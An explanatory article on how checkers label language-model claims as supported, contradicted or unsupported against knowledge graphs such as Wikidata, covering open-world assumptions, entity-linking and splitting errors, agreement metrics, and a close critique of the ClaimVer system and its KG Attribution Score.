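# Checking whether generated text is supported by a knowledge graph, claim by claim

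## What it means for a knowledge graph to support a claim

Language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, write fluent text that is sometimes false. One way to check the text is to compare each statement with a knowledge graph, a store of facts in which named relations link entities such as people, places and prizes. Wikidata, a public graph with more than 100 million items that volunteers edit, is a common choice; DBpedia and Freebase are others. A program called a checker makes the comparison and labels each statement supported if facts from the graph establish it, contradicted if they conflict with it, or unsupported if they do neither.

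This kind of checking is appealing because a reader can look up the facts behind every verdict. But readers can easily misread "supported" as "true", "contradicted" as "false", and "unsupported" as "probably made up".

A knowledge graph is made up of triples, each stating one fact as a subject, relation and object, such as (Marie Curie, place of birth, Warsaw). The subject is an entity, and the object is either another entity or a plain value such as a date or a number. *Completeness, Recall, and Negation in Open-World Knowledge Bases* (Razniewski, Arnaout and colleagues, 2023) defines a knowledge graph as a finite set of positive statements of this kind. Most graphs have no way to record that something is not the case. The text is checked as a series of claims, each a single statement that a reader can check by itself. "She won it in 1903" is not a claim in this sense until "she" and "it"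 are replaced with what they refer to.

### Attribution and truth

Attribution is the relation between a claim and an identified source that supports it. *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2021) defines it through a test called Attributable to Identified Sources (AIS). A system produces a sentence *s* and points to a set *P* of parts of a larger collection *K*. The sentence is attributable to *P* if an ordinary hearer would affirm, with a chosen level of confidence, "According to *P*, *s*", reading *s* relative to a given time *t*. *K* can be a set of web pages, and the paper also mentions the case where *K* is a knowledge graph and *P* is a part of it. For a checker of the kind described above, *P* is the retrieved subgraph, meaning the triples fetched as evidence.

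Much of the definition specifies what *s* means. Suppose a user asks a chatbot how old George Harrison was when his first solo album came out, and the chatbot answers "he was 25 years old". Nobody can check that sentence without knowing the question. Rashkin and colleagues therefore replace it with "George Harrison was 25 years old when 'Wonderwall Music' came out". This is the sentence's explicature, a paraphrase that has the same truth conditions and can be understood without the earlier conversation. A source that gives his date of birth (25 February 1943) and the month of release (November 1968) supports it, even though the hearer has to do a subtraction. If any part of an output lacks support, the whole output fails.

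AIS does not assess whether *s* is true, and Rashkin and colleagues leave the quality of the source to other measures. A true claim can therefore be unsupported if the graph is incomplete. Marie Curie held French citizenship, but her entry in the small example graph that Razniewski and colleagues use lists only Poland, so the claim that she was a French citizen would be unsupported. Errors in the graph can also make a false claim supported. If an editor mistakenly changed her birthplace in Wikidata to Kraków, a checker working correctly would mark "born in Kraków" as supported and "born in Warsaw" as contradicted.

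The AIS question has a yes-or-no answer. Many checkers split "no" into two labels, because a claim that conflicts with the evidence needs correction, while a claim that the evidence does not address needs more evidence. This split comes from research on entailment, where one text entails another if anyone who accepts the first must accept the second. *RefChecker* (Hu, Ru and colleagues, 2024) uses the labels Entailment, Contradiction and Neutral, which correspond to supported, contradicted and unsupported. *LLMpedia* (2026) uses "supported", "refuted" and "insufficient" for the same three.

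### Four claims about Marie Curie

Suppose a graph holds three triples about Marie Curie: she was born in Warsaw, she received the Nobel Prize in Physics, and she received the Nobel Prize in Chemistry. A language model writes a short biography claiming that she was born in Kraków, won the physics prize, played the violin, and won the Nobel Prize in Literature.

The physics prize is the easy case. A triple matches the claim, so it is supported.

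The graph contradicts the claim that she was born in Kraków, although no triple denies it. This verdict depends on the extra premise that place of birth is a single-valued relation, meaning that each subject has only one correct object. If she was born in Warsaw, she was not born in Kraków. But if the biography had said she was born in Poland, a checker that only compared names would wrongly report a contradiction because the names differ. It would need a further triple placing Warsaw in Poland to avoid this error.

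The violin claim is unsupported. The graph contains nothing about her hobbies, and it is hard to see how any graph could settle the claim by listing them all. Razniewski and colleagues use hobbies as their example of a relation for which a complete list is ill-defined. Albert Einstein played the violin, but it is unclear whether going for a walk or eating chocolate would also count as a hobby.

The claim that Marie Curie won the Nobel Prize in Literature is unsupported rather than contradicted, even though it is false and the graph lists her Nobel Prizes without that one. A person can receive any number of awards, and nothing in the three triples rules out another. If the graph also had a completeness assertion, a separate statement that it records all of her awards, the absence of the literature prize would count as evidence and the claim would be contradicted.

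These last verdicts follow the open-world assumption, under which a fact missing from the graph is unknown, not false. *Machine Knowledge* (2020) illustrates this with a graph that holds 500 songs by Bob Dylan. Such a graph can only support the answer "maybe" to the question of whether Dylan wrote the anthem of Vanuatu, however unlikely that is. The answer can become "no" if the graph lists another composer for the anthem, so a triple that does not mention Dylan can contradict a claim about him. The closed-world assumption instead treats every missing triple as false. *A Review of Relational Machine Learning for Knowledge Graphs* (2015) gives the example of a graph with no triple connecting Leonard Nimoy to *Star Wars*. The closed-world reading is that he was not in the film, while the open-world reading is that it is unknown whether he was. RDF, the standard format for publishing triples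 on the web, uses the open-world assumption.

Razniewski and colleagues point out that a checker can never answer "no" under a strict open-world reading, while under a closed-world reading it answers "no" wherever the graph has a gap. They describe a compromise, the partial completeness assumption: if the graph has at least one object for a subject and relation, the checker assumes it has them all. This often holds, and it works very well for birthplaces. But it fails on the example graph in their own survey, which lists the physics prize and the Franklin Medal but omits the chemistry prize. A checker using the assumption would mark a true claim about the chemistry Nobel as contradicted. The reliability of a "contradicted" verdict therefore depends on knowing whether the assumption holds for the relation involved.

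When a language model gives the verdicts, its prompt has to state when a claim counts as refuted. The prompt in *LLMpedia* reserves "refuted" for claims that an explicit statement in the evidence contradicts, and it gives three worked examples. Without this rule, according to the paper, a model mistakes missing evidence for contrary evidence and overstates the rate of false claims.

### The steps of a checker, and how each can fail

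A checker splits the text into claims, matches the names in them to entries in the graph, retrieves triples, gives a verdict on each claim and combines the verdicts into a score. *ClaimVer* (Dammu, Naidu and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that performs all of these steps. An error at any step can cause a wrong verdict, and the verdict alone does not show where the error occurred.

Splitting a sentence into triples can lose part of its meaning. Hu and colleagues give the triple (Trump, president of, US), which was correct in 2018 and incorrect in 2022. *TriQua* (Liu, Thoma and Rettinger, 2026) gives the example of a sentence that puts the population of France at 64.5 million as of 2026, excluding the overseas departments. The triple (France, has population of, 64.5 million) omits both conditions, so a checker may judge it false by comparing it with a correct figure for another year.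 *TriQua* attaches the conditions to the triple as qualifiers, as Wikidata does.

Splitting too little causes a different problem. In an error analysis, *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) describes multi-part statements that were left whole and marked as supported when the evidence covered only some of the parts. How often such problems occur depends on the text. *VetScore* (2026), which studies answers to veterinary questions, reports that a manual check of 120 segments found problems in 11, most of them minor; five were slight shifts in meaning. Correcting the problems changed the combined scores by an average of 0.006 over the whole sample.

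It may be better not to split short claims at all. Liu and colleagues gave the open model Qwen3.5-397B the evidence along with each claim. It reached an F1 score (explained below) of 86.2 when it judged claims whole, 81.1 when it first broke them into plain triples, and 85.9 when it used triples with qualifiers. This test favours whole claims because it involves no search for evidence, and small claims might help most with search.

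Mistakes in entity linking, the matching of a name to the right entry in the graph, can lead to a wrong verdict, or to a right one for the wrong reason. If a text says "Curie was born in Warsaw", meaning Marie Curie, and the checker links the name to Pierre Curie, who was born in Paris, it finds a contradiction in a true claim. If the sentence is "Curie won the Nobel Prize in Physics", the same mistake still gives the right verdict, because Pierre won it too. *Schema-Aware Planning and Hybrid Knowledge Toolset for Reliable Knowledge Graph Triple Verification* (2026) describes a method that first looks for an exact keyword match in Wikidata and, if there is none, takes the entry whose meaning is closest by a numerical measure. The closest entry may still be the wrong one. *Harnessing Deep LLM Participation for Robust Entity Linking* (2025) sorts the mistakes of one recent linker and finds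 three kinds about equally often: an entry that is too broad, an entry that is too narrow, and no answer even though the right entry was among the candidates. When the linker gives no answer, the checker has no triples to compare with the claim and labels it "unsupported".

Entity linking errors can make a knowledge graph appear to contradict claims that it doesn't. In a small experiment in *GOFAI meets Generative AI* (2025), a program checked 76 of GPT-4.1's claims about Shakespeare, Jane Austen, Karl Marx and the Second World War against Wikidata. It confirmed 36 and reported 26 as contradicted, but manual inspection showed that 24 of those 26 were entity linking failures. For instance, a search for "Hamlet" returned the 1948 film instead of the play, so the check on its author failed. The program used a plain search function to link entities, and better linkers exist.

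Retrieval errors are mostly omissions. If the checker doesn't retrieve the triple that decides a claim, it labels the claim unsupported, even if the graph supports or contradicts it. The result looks the same as when the triple is missing from the graph. Such gaps are common for some relations. In the same experiment, none of nine claims about who influenced whom matched a triple, because Wikidata records few such links. Retrieval also limits the use of completeness assertions, because a list that is complete in the graph may not be complete once retrieved. A graph may list all of Marie Curie's awards, but a checker that fetches only the ten triples that look most relevant can't assume it has them all.

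Each claim also appears to need its own evidence. In *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification*, Akhter, Ruggeri and colleagues (2026) split 399 rumours from Twitter into 1,169 sub-claims and had people mark the passages relevant to each. Splitting significantly improved the final verdicts only when every sub-claim came with its own passages. Repeating the same evidence under each sub-claim did not help and often made the verdicts worse. The evidence was news text, but the finding should also apply to triples.

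The verdict step needs rules for compound claims. The prompt in *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) tells the model to count a claim as supported only if the evidence establishes all of it, to count it as contradicted if the evidence contradicts any part, and not to fill gaps from memory. Under these rules, "born in Warsaw and winner of the literature prize" is unsupported, and "born in Kraków and winner of the physics prize" is contradicted.

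The rule against using memory is the hardest to enforce. A language model that has read about Marie Curie can accept the claim that she won the physics prize without any triple to support it. Hu and colleagues had people label more than 10,000 claims against reference texts, then gave the same claims to several models. Of the 2,622 claims that people had labelled neutral, Claude 2, an Anthropic model from 2023, labelled only 226 neutral, 1,830 contradicted and 566 supported. To test whether memory was the cause, they blanked out the relevant words in the references, so that the correct label became neutral. On claims from GPT-4's answers in tasks with clean references, Claude 2 gave that label 11% of the time and GPT-4 53%. A model did the blanking, so some clues may have remained. The models and figures are out of date, but any checker with knowledge of its own has this weakness.

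The last step is to combine the verdicts on individual claims into a score for the whole text. The Curie biography has one supported claim, one contradicted and two unsupported, so 25% of its claims are supported. Hu and colleagues also suggest counting +1 for supported, 0 for neutral and −1 for contradicted. On that scale the biography averages zero, the same as a text with four unsupported claims and no known errors. Under their strictest rule, a single contradicted claim makes the whole text contradicted, so longer texts are more likely to fail. If a checker wrongly marks 2% of good claims as contradicted, independently each time, a flawless text of 30 claims has a 45% chance of being marked contradicted.

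Liu and colleagues instead give partial credit. They count the main triple and each qualifier as separate units, so the sentence about France loses one of its three units if the year is wrong. The total also depends on how the checker handles uncertain sub-claims. Akhter and colleagues found that when labels on sub-claims are unreliable, abstaining harms the final verdict much less than giving a confident wrong label.

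### Measuring agreement with people

Researchers test a checker by comparing its labels with those people give the same claims. Suppose, ignoring contradicted claims for simplicity, that people label 80 of 100 claims supported and the other 20 unsupported, and the checker agrees on 78 of the 80 and 8 of the 20.

| | Checker: supported | Checker: unsupported | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **People: supported** | 78 | 2 | 80 |
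| **People: unsupported** | 12 | 8 | 20 |
| **Total** | 90 | 10 | 100 |

Accuracy, the share of claims on which the two agree, is (78 + 8) / 100, or 86%. That is only 6 points above the 80% that a program would score by printing "supported" every time.

Precision and recall are calculated separately for each verdict. For "unsupported", precision is the share of the checker's flags that people confirm, 8 of 10 or 80%. Recall is the share of the unsupported claims that the checker catches, 8 of 20 or 40%. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, 2 × 0.80 × 0.40 / (0.80 + 0.40), which is 0.53. The same calculation for "supported" gives an F1 of 0.92, and macro-F1, the unweighted average of the two F1 scores, is 0.73. For someone who wants a checker to catch unsupported claims, the first number to look at is the 40% recall, which means the checker missed 12 of the 20.

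Cohen's kappa corrects for agreement by luck. *Seeing Clearly without Training* (2026) explains it as a comparison between the observed agreement, *p*ₒ, and the agreement *p*ₑ to expect if both sides labelled at random but kept their own habits:

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

People label 80% of claims "supported" and the checker labels 90%, so by chance both would choose "supported" on 0.8 × 0.9 = 72% of claims and "unsupported" on 0.2 × 0.1 = 2%. That makes *p*ₑ 0.74, and kappa is (0.86 − 0.74) / 0.26, or about 0.46. A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement, and 0 is no better than chance. *Statistically Significant Results On Biases and Errors of LLMs* (2025) cites 0.60 as a usual minimum for strong agreement and notes that the minimum is 0.80 in many texts. The language models it compared as judges of the same material had an average kappa of 0.118. In one category, they agreed on a high percentage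 of items because one label was so common.

*Balanced Accuracy* (2025) argues that kappa's correction for chance is irrelevant when the right answers are known, and that kappa can fall towards zero when one verdict is rare. If the checker in the table had the same recall on each verdict but checked a text in which only one claim in 100 is unsupported, its accuracy would rise to 97% and its kappa would fall to 0.19. The paper proposes using balanced accuracy instead, which is the average of the recall on each verdict. For this checker it is (97.5% + 40%) / 2, or about 69%, regardless of the proportion of unsupported claims.

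The objection has some merit, but it assumes that the human labels are correct. Inconsistency in those labels limits how reliably any checker can agree with people. In the AIS study of Rashkin and colleagues, pairs of trained annotators agreed about attribution in 88% to 92% of cases. Krippendorff's alpha, a chance-corrected measure similar to kappa, was between 0.69 and 0.79. On a preliminary question, whether a news summary was understandable without its source, annotators matched the experts' consensus 60% of the time, and alpha was −0.04, no better than chance.

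All of these measures assess item-level agreement, which is whether the checker and a person give the same verdict on the same claim. Similar overall support rates are much weaker evidence that the checker matches human judgment. Suppose the checker flags 20 of 100 claims as unsupported and people flag a different 20. The support rate is 80% in both cases, but the verdicts match on only 60 claims, and kappa is −0.25.

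### Systems that make triples but check them against text

Two well-known systems are easy to confuse with checkers of this kind because they also use triples, but they take those triples from the text being checked and use ordinary prose as evidence.

*GraphEval* (Sansford, Richardson and colleagues, 2024) checks text that a language model wrote from a document, such as a summary of a news article. A language model first converts the text into a small graph of triples. A separate entailment model then compares each triple with the document, and the whole text counts as inconsistent if the probability of an inconsistency exceeds 0.5 for any triple. The graph contains only what the text asserts, including its errors, so it can supply claims to check but no evidence. On three sets of human-labelled summaries, checking individual triples raised balanced accuracy by an average of 6.2 points over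 giving the entailment model the whole text. The gain was negligible on the set whose summaries averaged only 18 words, since such short texts contain little to separate. Sansford and colleagues acknowledge that converting text into triples may lose some information.

A different system is also called GraphEval. *Evaluating the Factuality of Large Language Models using Large-Scale Knowledge Graphs* (2024) draws questions from a real knowledge graph and puts them to a model to test the model's factual knowledge. The graph supplies both the facts and the questions, and the method does not start from an existing text to be checked.

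RefChecker is more similar, since it uses the same three verdicts. One model extracts triples from an answer, and another compares each triple with a reference, which can be a Wikipedia passage, a set of retrieved web pages, or a document in the prompt. Hu and colleagues tested this on 2,100 answers from seven models. After they combined the verdicts for each answer, checking by triples scored about 10 points of macro-F1 higher on average than checking the whole answer at once, though Claude 2 did worse with triples. Their results also include a real example of the problem shown in the table above. On tasks with clean references, the small model Mistral 7B, prompted with three examples, had higher accuracy than GPT-4 (84.5% to 80.2%) but lower macro-F1 (44 to 58).

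The method still works with models from 2026, at least by one measure. On 157 biographies, Liu and colleagues found a correlation of 0.89 between the share of facts that people judged supported and the share that RefChecker, using Qwen3.5-397B, judged supported. Because the correlation compares rates per biography, it doesn't show whether people and RefChecker rejected the same claims. RefChecker and Sansford and colleagues' GraphEval also don't have to find the right Curie in a database, account for a person having only one birthplace, or handle a prize missing from the database. Their good results are therefore weak evidence about how well a checker would work against Wikidata.

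## ClaimVer: checking open text against Wikidata

ClaimVer (Dammu et al., 2024) takes its evidence from Wikidata. To judge a claim, it must first find the right entries in the graph and the right triples about them. It accepts any text, such as a chatbot's answer or a social media post, and returns a verdict on each claim, the triples behind the verdict, a short written reason, and a score for the whole text. The paper's labels Attributable, Extrapolatory and Contradictory correspond to supported, unsupported and contradicted.

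Checking each claim separately gives readers more detail than a single label. In one of the paper's examples, the fact-checking site HealthFeedback rated a text about autism inaccurate as a whole. ClaimVer marks only the claim that vaccines cause autism as contradicted, and the two claims before it as unsupported.

### From a sentence to a set of triples

Another example is a sentence stating that the aircraft maker Airbus is "based in Blagnac, France, a suburb of Toulouse", is active across Europe, and makes about half of the world's jet airliners.

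ClaimVer first runs named entity recognition, which picks out the names in the text. It uses coreference resolution to find which words refer to the same thing, so that a claim containing "it" or "she" can be understood on its own. Entity linking then connects the names to Wikidata.

Next, a program called Woolnet looks for chains of triples that connect these entries. It runs a breadth-first search from several entries at once, expanding each search in turn and visiting everything one step from a starting point before anything two steps away. When two searches meet, Woolnet traces the path back to both starting points and keeps it if it is short enough and has no loops. Dammu and colleagues allow at most three hops (triples in a row) between two entries and at most four paths. They report that looser limits bring in less relevant triples, but they don't report how often the search finds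 the triple needed to judge a claim.

The paper's examples show the effects of this method. One text says that Pope Benedict XVI never appointed anyone significant within the Catholic Church. The evidence against it is a two-hop path through a little-known churchman, Rutilio del Riego Jáñez, whom Benedict XVI appointed and whose religion is Catholic. For the Airbus sentence, two of the triples place Airbus Operations S.A.S. and Blagnac in France. Together they form a path from the company to Blagnac, but the same kind of path would connect the company to any town in France.

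Path search is also poorly suited to finding contradictions, because the triple that contradicts a claim often involves an entity that the text does not mention. Suppose a text claims that Marie Curie was born in Kraków. In a graph that records citizenship and the country of each city, the shortest path runs from Marie Curie to Poland to Kraków and does not include her birthplace. The path that includes it runs from Marie Curie to Warsaw to Poland to Kraków. At three hops, this path is just within the limit, but it may be left out because only four paths are kept. If the text had said Lisbon, the path through Warsaw would probably be too long, and ClaimVer would label the claim unsupported even though the graph contradicts it.

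A search for paths between entities is also likely to miss dates and numbers, because they are end points in the graph and connect to nothing else.

### One model splits, selects and judges

A single language model then receives the text and all the retrieved triples in one prompt. For each claim, it returns the exact words of the claim, a verdict, the relevant triples and a reason.

Dammu and colleagues give two arguments for doing all this in one pass. The first is that handling each claim separately could make the number of queries grow exponentially. This seems overstated, since one query per claim means only linear growth. The second argument is better. The subject of "based in Blagnac" doesn't appear until the end of the Airbus sentence, so a model given only those words could not identify the company they describe.

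GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, did not perform well enough with a simple prompt, and its most common error was a wrong verdict. Dammu and colleagues therefore used two detailed prompts in sequence to generate examples with GPT-4, checked them by hand, and used them to fine-tune eight open models with 2 to 11 billion parameters. Two automatic checks test whether every triple the model cites was among those retrieved and whether every claim matches a string in the text. They catch invented evidence but can't show whether real evidence is sufficient.

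ClaimVer's third verdict, unsupported, is an advantage over checkers that must choose between true and false. *ClaimPKG* (2025), a later system that also checks claims against a knowledge graph, instructs its model to treat the triples as all the relevant knowledge that can be retrieved. The model must also count a negative statement as true if the triples do not include the fact it denies. If the graph lacked Marie Curie's chemistry prize, a model following these instructions would label "Marie Curie did not win the Nobel Prize in Chemistry" as true.

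### Verdicts that go beyond the triples

The fine-tuned model Solar-10.7B splits the Airbus sentence into three claims. It marks the first, about where Airbus is based, as supported by three triples: the country of Airbus Operations S.A.S. is France, the headquarters of Airbus Corporate Jets is in Toulouse, and Blagnac is in France. It marks the other two, about Europe and about jet airliners, as unsupported, with no relevant triples.

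The claim has three parts: that Airbus is based in Blagnac, that Blagnac is in France, and that Blagnac is a suburb of Toulouse. The triples support only the second part. One places Blagnac in France, and the other two are about related companies, but neither places a company in Blagnac. Yet the model wrote in its explanation that the triples confirm that Blagnac is a suburb of Toulouse. It may have taken this from its training data or from the sentence it was checking.

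Two other examples have the same problem. In one, the text says that Robert Swenson played Bane, a minor villain, in the film *Batman & Robin*, but the only triple lists him as a cast member and doesn't mention Bane. The written reason correctly calls Swenson's involvement in the film "a requirement" for the claim, but his involvement doesn't establish that he played Bane. In the other, the text calls Crater Lake the main feature of Crater Lake National Park, but the triple only places the lake in the park. The written reason weakens "main feature" to "significant feature", which the triple doesn't establish either.

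Three of the six supported verdicts in the paper's table of examples are more favourable than the evidence justifies. That proportion may not hold elsewhere, because the sample is small and the examples were chosen to illustrate the method. But the three verdicts also break the rule in the paper's labelling prompt, which reserves "Attributable" for text whose every claim is directly present in the triples.

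The contradicted verdicts are mixed. The triples about Benedict XVI show that he appointed a Catholic but do not specify the office, so they do not quite refute a claim about appointing anyone "significant". The verdict on Southwest Airlines is sound, because the text claims that the airline has never operated any Boeing 737 models and a triple lists it as an operator of the 737 MAX. A single counterexample refutes a claim that something never happened, so a graph containing only positive facts can contradict such a claim even if the graph is incomplete.

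### The KG Attribution Score

ClaimVer combines its verdicts into a KG Attribution Score (KAS), which Dammu and colleagues intend for tasks such as ranking and filtering texts. The calculation starts by giving each claim a number according to its verdict:

| Verdict | Claim score |
|---|---|
| Supported | 2 |
| Unsupported, with related triples | 1 |
| Unsupported, with no related triples | 0 |
| Contradicted | −1 |

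Each claim also gets a triplet match score (TMS), which measures how closely the triples resemble it:

TMS = 0.5 × SS + 0.5 × EPR

SS is semantic similarity, a number for how close the claim and the triples are in meaning. EPR is the share of the claim's entities that appear in the triples. Dammu and colleagues suggest that the match score can stand in for the model's confidence, but it mostly measures whether the claim and the triples are about the same things. The doubtful Crater Lake claim has the highest match score in the table, 0.942.

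The last step multiplies each claim score by its match score, combines the products into one number *x*, and converts *x* to a value between 0 and 1:

KAS = 1 / (1 + e^(−γ*x*)), with γ = 1 if *x* ≥ 0 and γ = 3 if *x* < 0

The formula in the paper defines *x* as the sum of the products over all claims. But the printed scores fit the mean instead. The Crater Lake text has one supported claim with a match score of 0.942 and one unsupported claim with no triples, so the products are 1.884 and 0. Their mean is 0.942, which gives a KAS of 0.7195, and the paper prints 0.719. Their sum would give 0.868. The same calculation for all six examples gives:

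| Text | Match scores and verdicts | Printed KAS | Using the mean | Using the sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Grey's Anatomy* | 0.852 supported, 0.637 supported | 0.818 | 0.816 | 0.952 |
| Bane | 0.788 supported, 0.882 supported, 0 unsupported | 0.752 | 0.753 | 0.966 |
| Crater Lake | 0.942 supported, 0 unsupported | 0.719 | 0.720 | 0.868 |
| Airbus | 0.505 supported, 0 unsupported, 0 unsupported | 0.583 | 0.583 | 0.733 |
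| Benedict XVI | 0.781 contradicted, 0.065 unsupported | 0.248 | 0.255 | 0.105 |
| Southwest Airlines | 0.933 contradicted | 0.057 | 0.057 | 0.057 |

The mean is off by 0.007 for Benedict XVI and by 0.002 for *Grey's Anatomy*, which is more than rounding explains, but the sum is much further off in every text with more than one claim. The difference matters to anyone who implements the score from the formula. The sum pushes the scores of long texts towards 0 or 1 because they contain more claims. The mean avoids this, but it limits the score to a range of about 0.05 to 0.88, so even a perfectly supported text can't reach 1.

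The score also hides a lot. The following texts are invented, each has four claims, and every claim with triples has a match score of 0.9:

| Verdicts | KAS (using the mean) |
|---|---|
| Four supported | 0.86 |
| Three supported, one contradicted | 0.75 |
| Four unsupported, all with related triples | 0.71 |
| One supported, two contradicted, one unsupported with no triples | 0.50 |
| Four unsupported, with no triples | 0.50 |
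| Four contradicted | 0.06 |

A text with a known error scores 0.75, about the same as the Bane text, in which the model found no errors. A text with two contradicted claims can get the same 0.50 as a text on which the graph has no information. A text with no supported claims can score 0.71 if the graph has triples on the same subject.

Dammu and colleagues say that errors should usually lower the score more than valid text raises it, and they use γ to do this. But γ changes only when *x* is below zero, that is, when contradicted claims already dominate the text. Above zero, a contradicted claim subtracts half of what a supported claim with the same match score adds. Filtering texts by KAS could therefore let through a long, mostly accurate answer with one serious error. Reporting the number of contradicted claims next to the score would avoid this.

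Wrong verdicts also raise the score. If the first Airbus claim were marked unsupported and kept its match score, the text's score would fall from 0.583 to 0.542. The same correction would lower the Crater Lake text's score from 0.719 to 0.616.

### What the test measured

Dammu and colleagues built their data from WikiQA, a set of questions with answers drawn from Wikipedia. They discarded the questions and kept answers that mention at least two Wikidata entities. The test set has 1,000 texts and 1,677 claims, of which 316 are supported, 1,068 unsupported and 293 contradicted.

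A model's claim counts as a match only if it is worded exactly like a claim in the reference data. Solar-10.7B, the best of the eight models, matched 1,031 of the 1,677 claims and was 89.2% accurate on those, so it got about 920 claims right, or 55% of the whole test set. Phi-3-mini, which has 4 billion parameters, had the lowest share, at 38%.

The 55% is a lower bound on how often the model was right. A sentence can often be split in several reasonable ways, and a split that differs from the reference by a single word fails to match, even if the verdict is correct. The paper also describes a strict rule that requires the cited triples to match the reference. If all 646 unmatched claims had correct verdicts, the total would be 93%, so the true figure could be anywhere between 55% and 93%. The 89.2% may not hold for the unmatched claims, because texts that are easy to split may also be easy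 to judge.

The mix of labels makes the accuracy harder to interpret. In the test set, 64% of claims are unsupported, so a program that was given the test claims and always answered "unsupported" would be 64% accurate. The paper does not report the mix among the matched claims or the recall for each verdict. The overall recall equals the accuracy in every row of its results, as it must when recall is averaged in proportion to how common each verdict is. The results therefore don't show how many of the contradicted claims the model caught, which matters most to someone looking for errors.

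The test also doesn't measure mistakes in entity linking and retrieval, because the reference labels describe how a claim relates to the triples that the search returned. If the search missed the deciding triple, the test counts "unsupported" as the correct answer. Some of the 1,068 unsupported claims may have that label because of gaps in Wikidata and others because the search failed, but the test doesn't distinguish them.

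GPT-4 produced the reference labels, as it did for the training data. Manual checks removed some errors, but Dammu and colleagues say some remained. The test therefore measures how well a small model learned to reproduce GPT-4's checked answers. Dammu and colleagues do not report, in the paper or its appendix, how often people agreed with the labels or with each other.

The labelling prompt gives reason for caution. In one of its examples, the triple (Marie Curie, discovered, radium) is treated as contradicting the claim that Isaac Newton discovered radium. The claim is false, but the triple contradicts it only if an element can have just one discoverer, and Marie Curie discovered radium with her husband Pierre. A model that learned this pattern could mark "Pierre Curie discovered radium" as contradicted if the graph listed only Marie. The prompt also defines text as "Contradictory" only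 if the triples contradict every claim in it. A span with one supported part and one contradicted part fits none of the three definitions well, so the labels depend on how the text was split.

### How splitting changes the verdicts

Dammu and colleagues acknowledge that the first Airbus claim could be split further, to check separately whether Blagnac is in France and whether it is a suburb of Toulouse, but they consider it difficult to control exactly how a model splits text. *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* found the same error in a different system, which marked multi-part statements as supported on partial evidence.

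Different methods split the same text into very different numbers of claims. Liu and colleagues used one model to split 200 long GPT-4 answers in three ways, which gave 5,198 plain triples, 10,686 full sentences, and 10,032 triples with qualifiers. In an average answer, one false claim would be 1 of about 26 plain triples or 1 of about 53 full sentences. Any score that averages over claims, including KAS, will change with the splitting method even if the text and the evidence stay the same.

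Finer splitting does not reliably help. Hu, Long and Wang (2024), in *Decomposition Dilemmas*, compared unsplit text with three splitting methods. They retrieved evidence for each part from Wikipedia or Google Search, had a checker score it, and combined the scores into one verdict. WICE contains single claims from Wikipedia, and FELM contains longer answers from ChatGPT. The figures are balanced accuracy in percent:

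| Test set | Checker | Unsplit | VeriScore | Wice method | FActScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WICE | AlignScore | 54.8 | 52.2 | 56.3 | 56.9 |
| WICE | MiniCheck | 80.0 | 74.7 | 76.8 | 71.1 |
| FELM | MiniCheck | 56.8 | 59.0 | 58.8 | 56.3 |
| FELM | GPT-4o-mini | 65.3 | 67.3 | 64.4 | 57.9 |

FActScore is designed to split text into the smallest possible facts, and it hurts the better checkers most. On FELM it produces almost nine claims per answer, against about five for the other two methods. Hu, Long and Wang conclude that splitting tends to help weak checkers and harm strong ones. Their explanation is that smaller claims are easier to judge, but each extra claim adds another chance of a splitting or retrieval error, and a strong checker gains little from the easier task. There are exceptions, such as GPT-4o-mini, which gained two points with VeriScore.

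They sort the splitting errors into four types: missing context, ambiguous wording, too many fragments, and changed meaning. FActScore mostly produces too many fragments. VeriScore, which keeps only claims it classifies as verifiable, more often omits information. From a passage about the Su-57 fighter jet, it dropped a sentence about what the aircraft's success depends on. Some of these errors are easy to repair. When a model reviewed and corrected the FActScore claims on FELM, balanced accuracy rose from 57.9% to 67.0%.

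The best size for a claim may depend on the checker. Lu, Ziems and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Decomposition for Optimal Claim Verification*, measured how confident several small checkers were in claims of different sizes. With retrieved evidence, Llama 3 8B was most confident about claims with one fact, while a fine-tuned T5 model was most confident about claims with four. They then trained a program to decide when to stop splitting claims, rewarding it when the checker became more confident. On claims of two or four facts from the search engine Perplexity, accuracy rose by an average of 12 percentage points.

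For ChatGPT's claims, the same method made the checker more confident but not more accurate. On claims with four facts and retrieved evidence, the checker's accuracy with this method was 0.65, compared with 0.81 to 0.89 for four fixed splitting methods. A checker's confidence therefore doesn't reliably show whether a text has been split well.

Splitting claims into parts still lowers scores with newer models. In addition to the Qwen3.5-397B tests described earlier, Liu and colleagues tested the smaller Qwen3.5-122B on short claims that came with their evidence. Its F1 was 87.6 on whole claims, but 81.5 when they were split into plain triples, 82.5 with sentences and 83.5 with triples and qualifiers. Scores fell mainly because a whole claim fails if the model rejects any part of it, so splitting led the model to reject more supported claims. Some of the apparent errors came from flawed or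 ambiguous labels in the test data.

Another concern is that ClaimVer retrieves one pool of triples for the whole text and relies on the model to choose among them. In Akhter and colleagues' study of Twitter rumours, splitting claims and giving each part its own evidence raised macro-F1 from 0.56 to 0.63, but the model also received the correct human verdict on each part. Without those verdicts, the score was 0.55. On a different dataset, splitting claims but repeating the same evidence for each part lowered macro-F1 from 0.76 to 0.69. ClaimVer could reduce this problem by selecting triples for each claim, but only if the model selects well, which it did not do in the Airbus example.

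These problems do not affect every text equally: in the veterinary answers of *VetScore*, most of the few faulty splits were minor.

A more promising approach is to split a claim when searching for evidence, but judge that evidence against the whole claim. Dey and Collomosse (2026), in *The Warrant Gap*, tested this on models with 4 to 9 billion parameters, similar in size to ClaimVer's. They first split claims rigidly by who, what, when, where, why and how. On FEVER, a set of claims about Wikipedia, this lowered the accuracy of Gemma 2 9B from 88.7% to 61.1%. When the model then rechecked its verdict against the full claim, accuracy rose to 78.7%.

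Dey and Collomosse also used a separate entailment model to check whether the text cited for each "supported" verdict entails the claim. On unsplit FEVER claims, Gemma 2 9B's verdicts were 88.7% accurate, but the text it cited for "supported" verdicts entailed the claim in only 49.7% of cases. Splitting the claims and then reconsidering raised that share to 59.3%. The entailment model's precision was 0.98 against human-marked evidence for 2,036 claims, so it rarely accepts bad evidence, though it may reject some good evidence.

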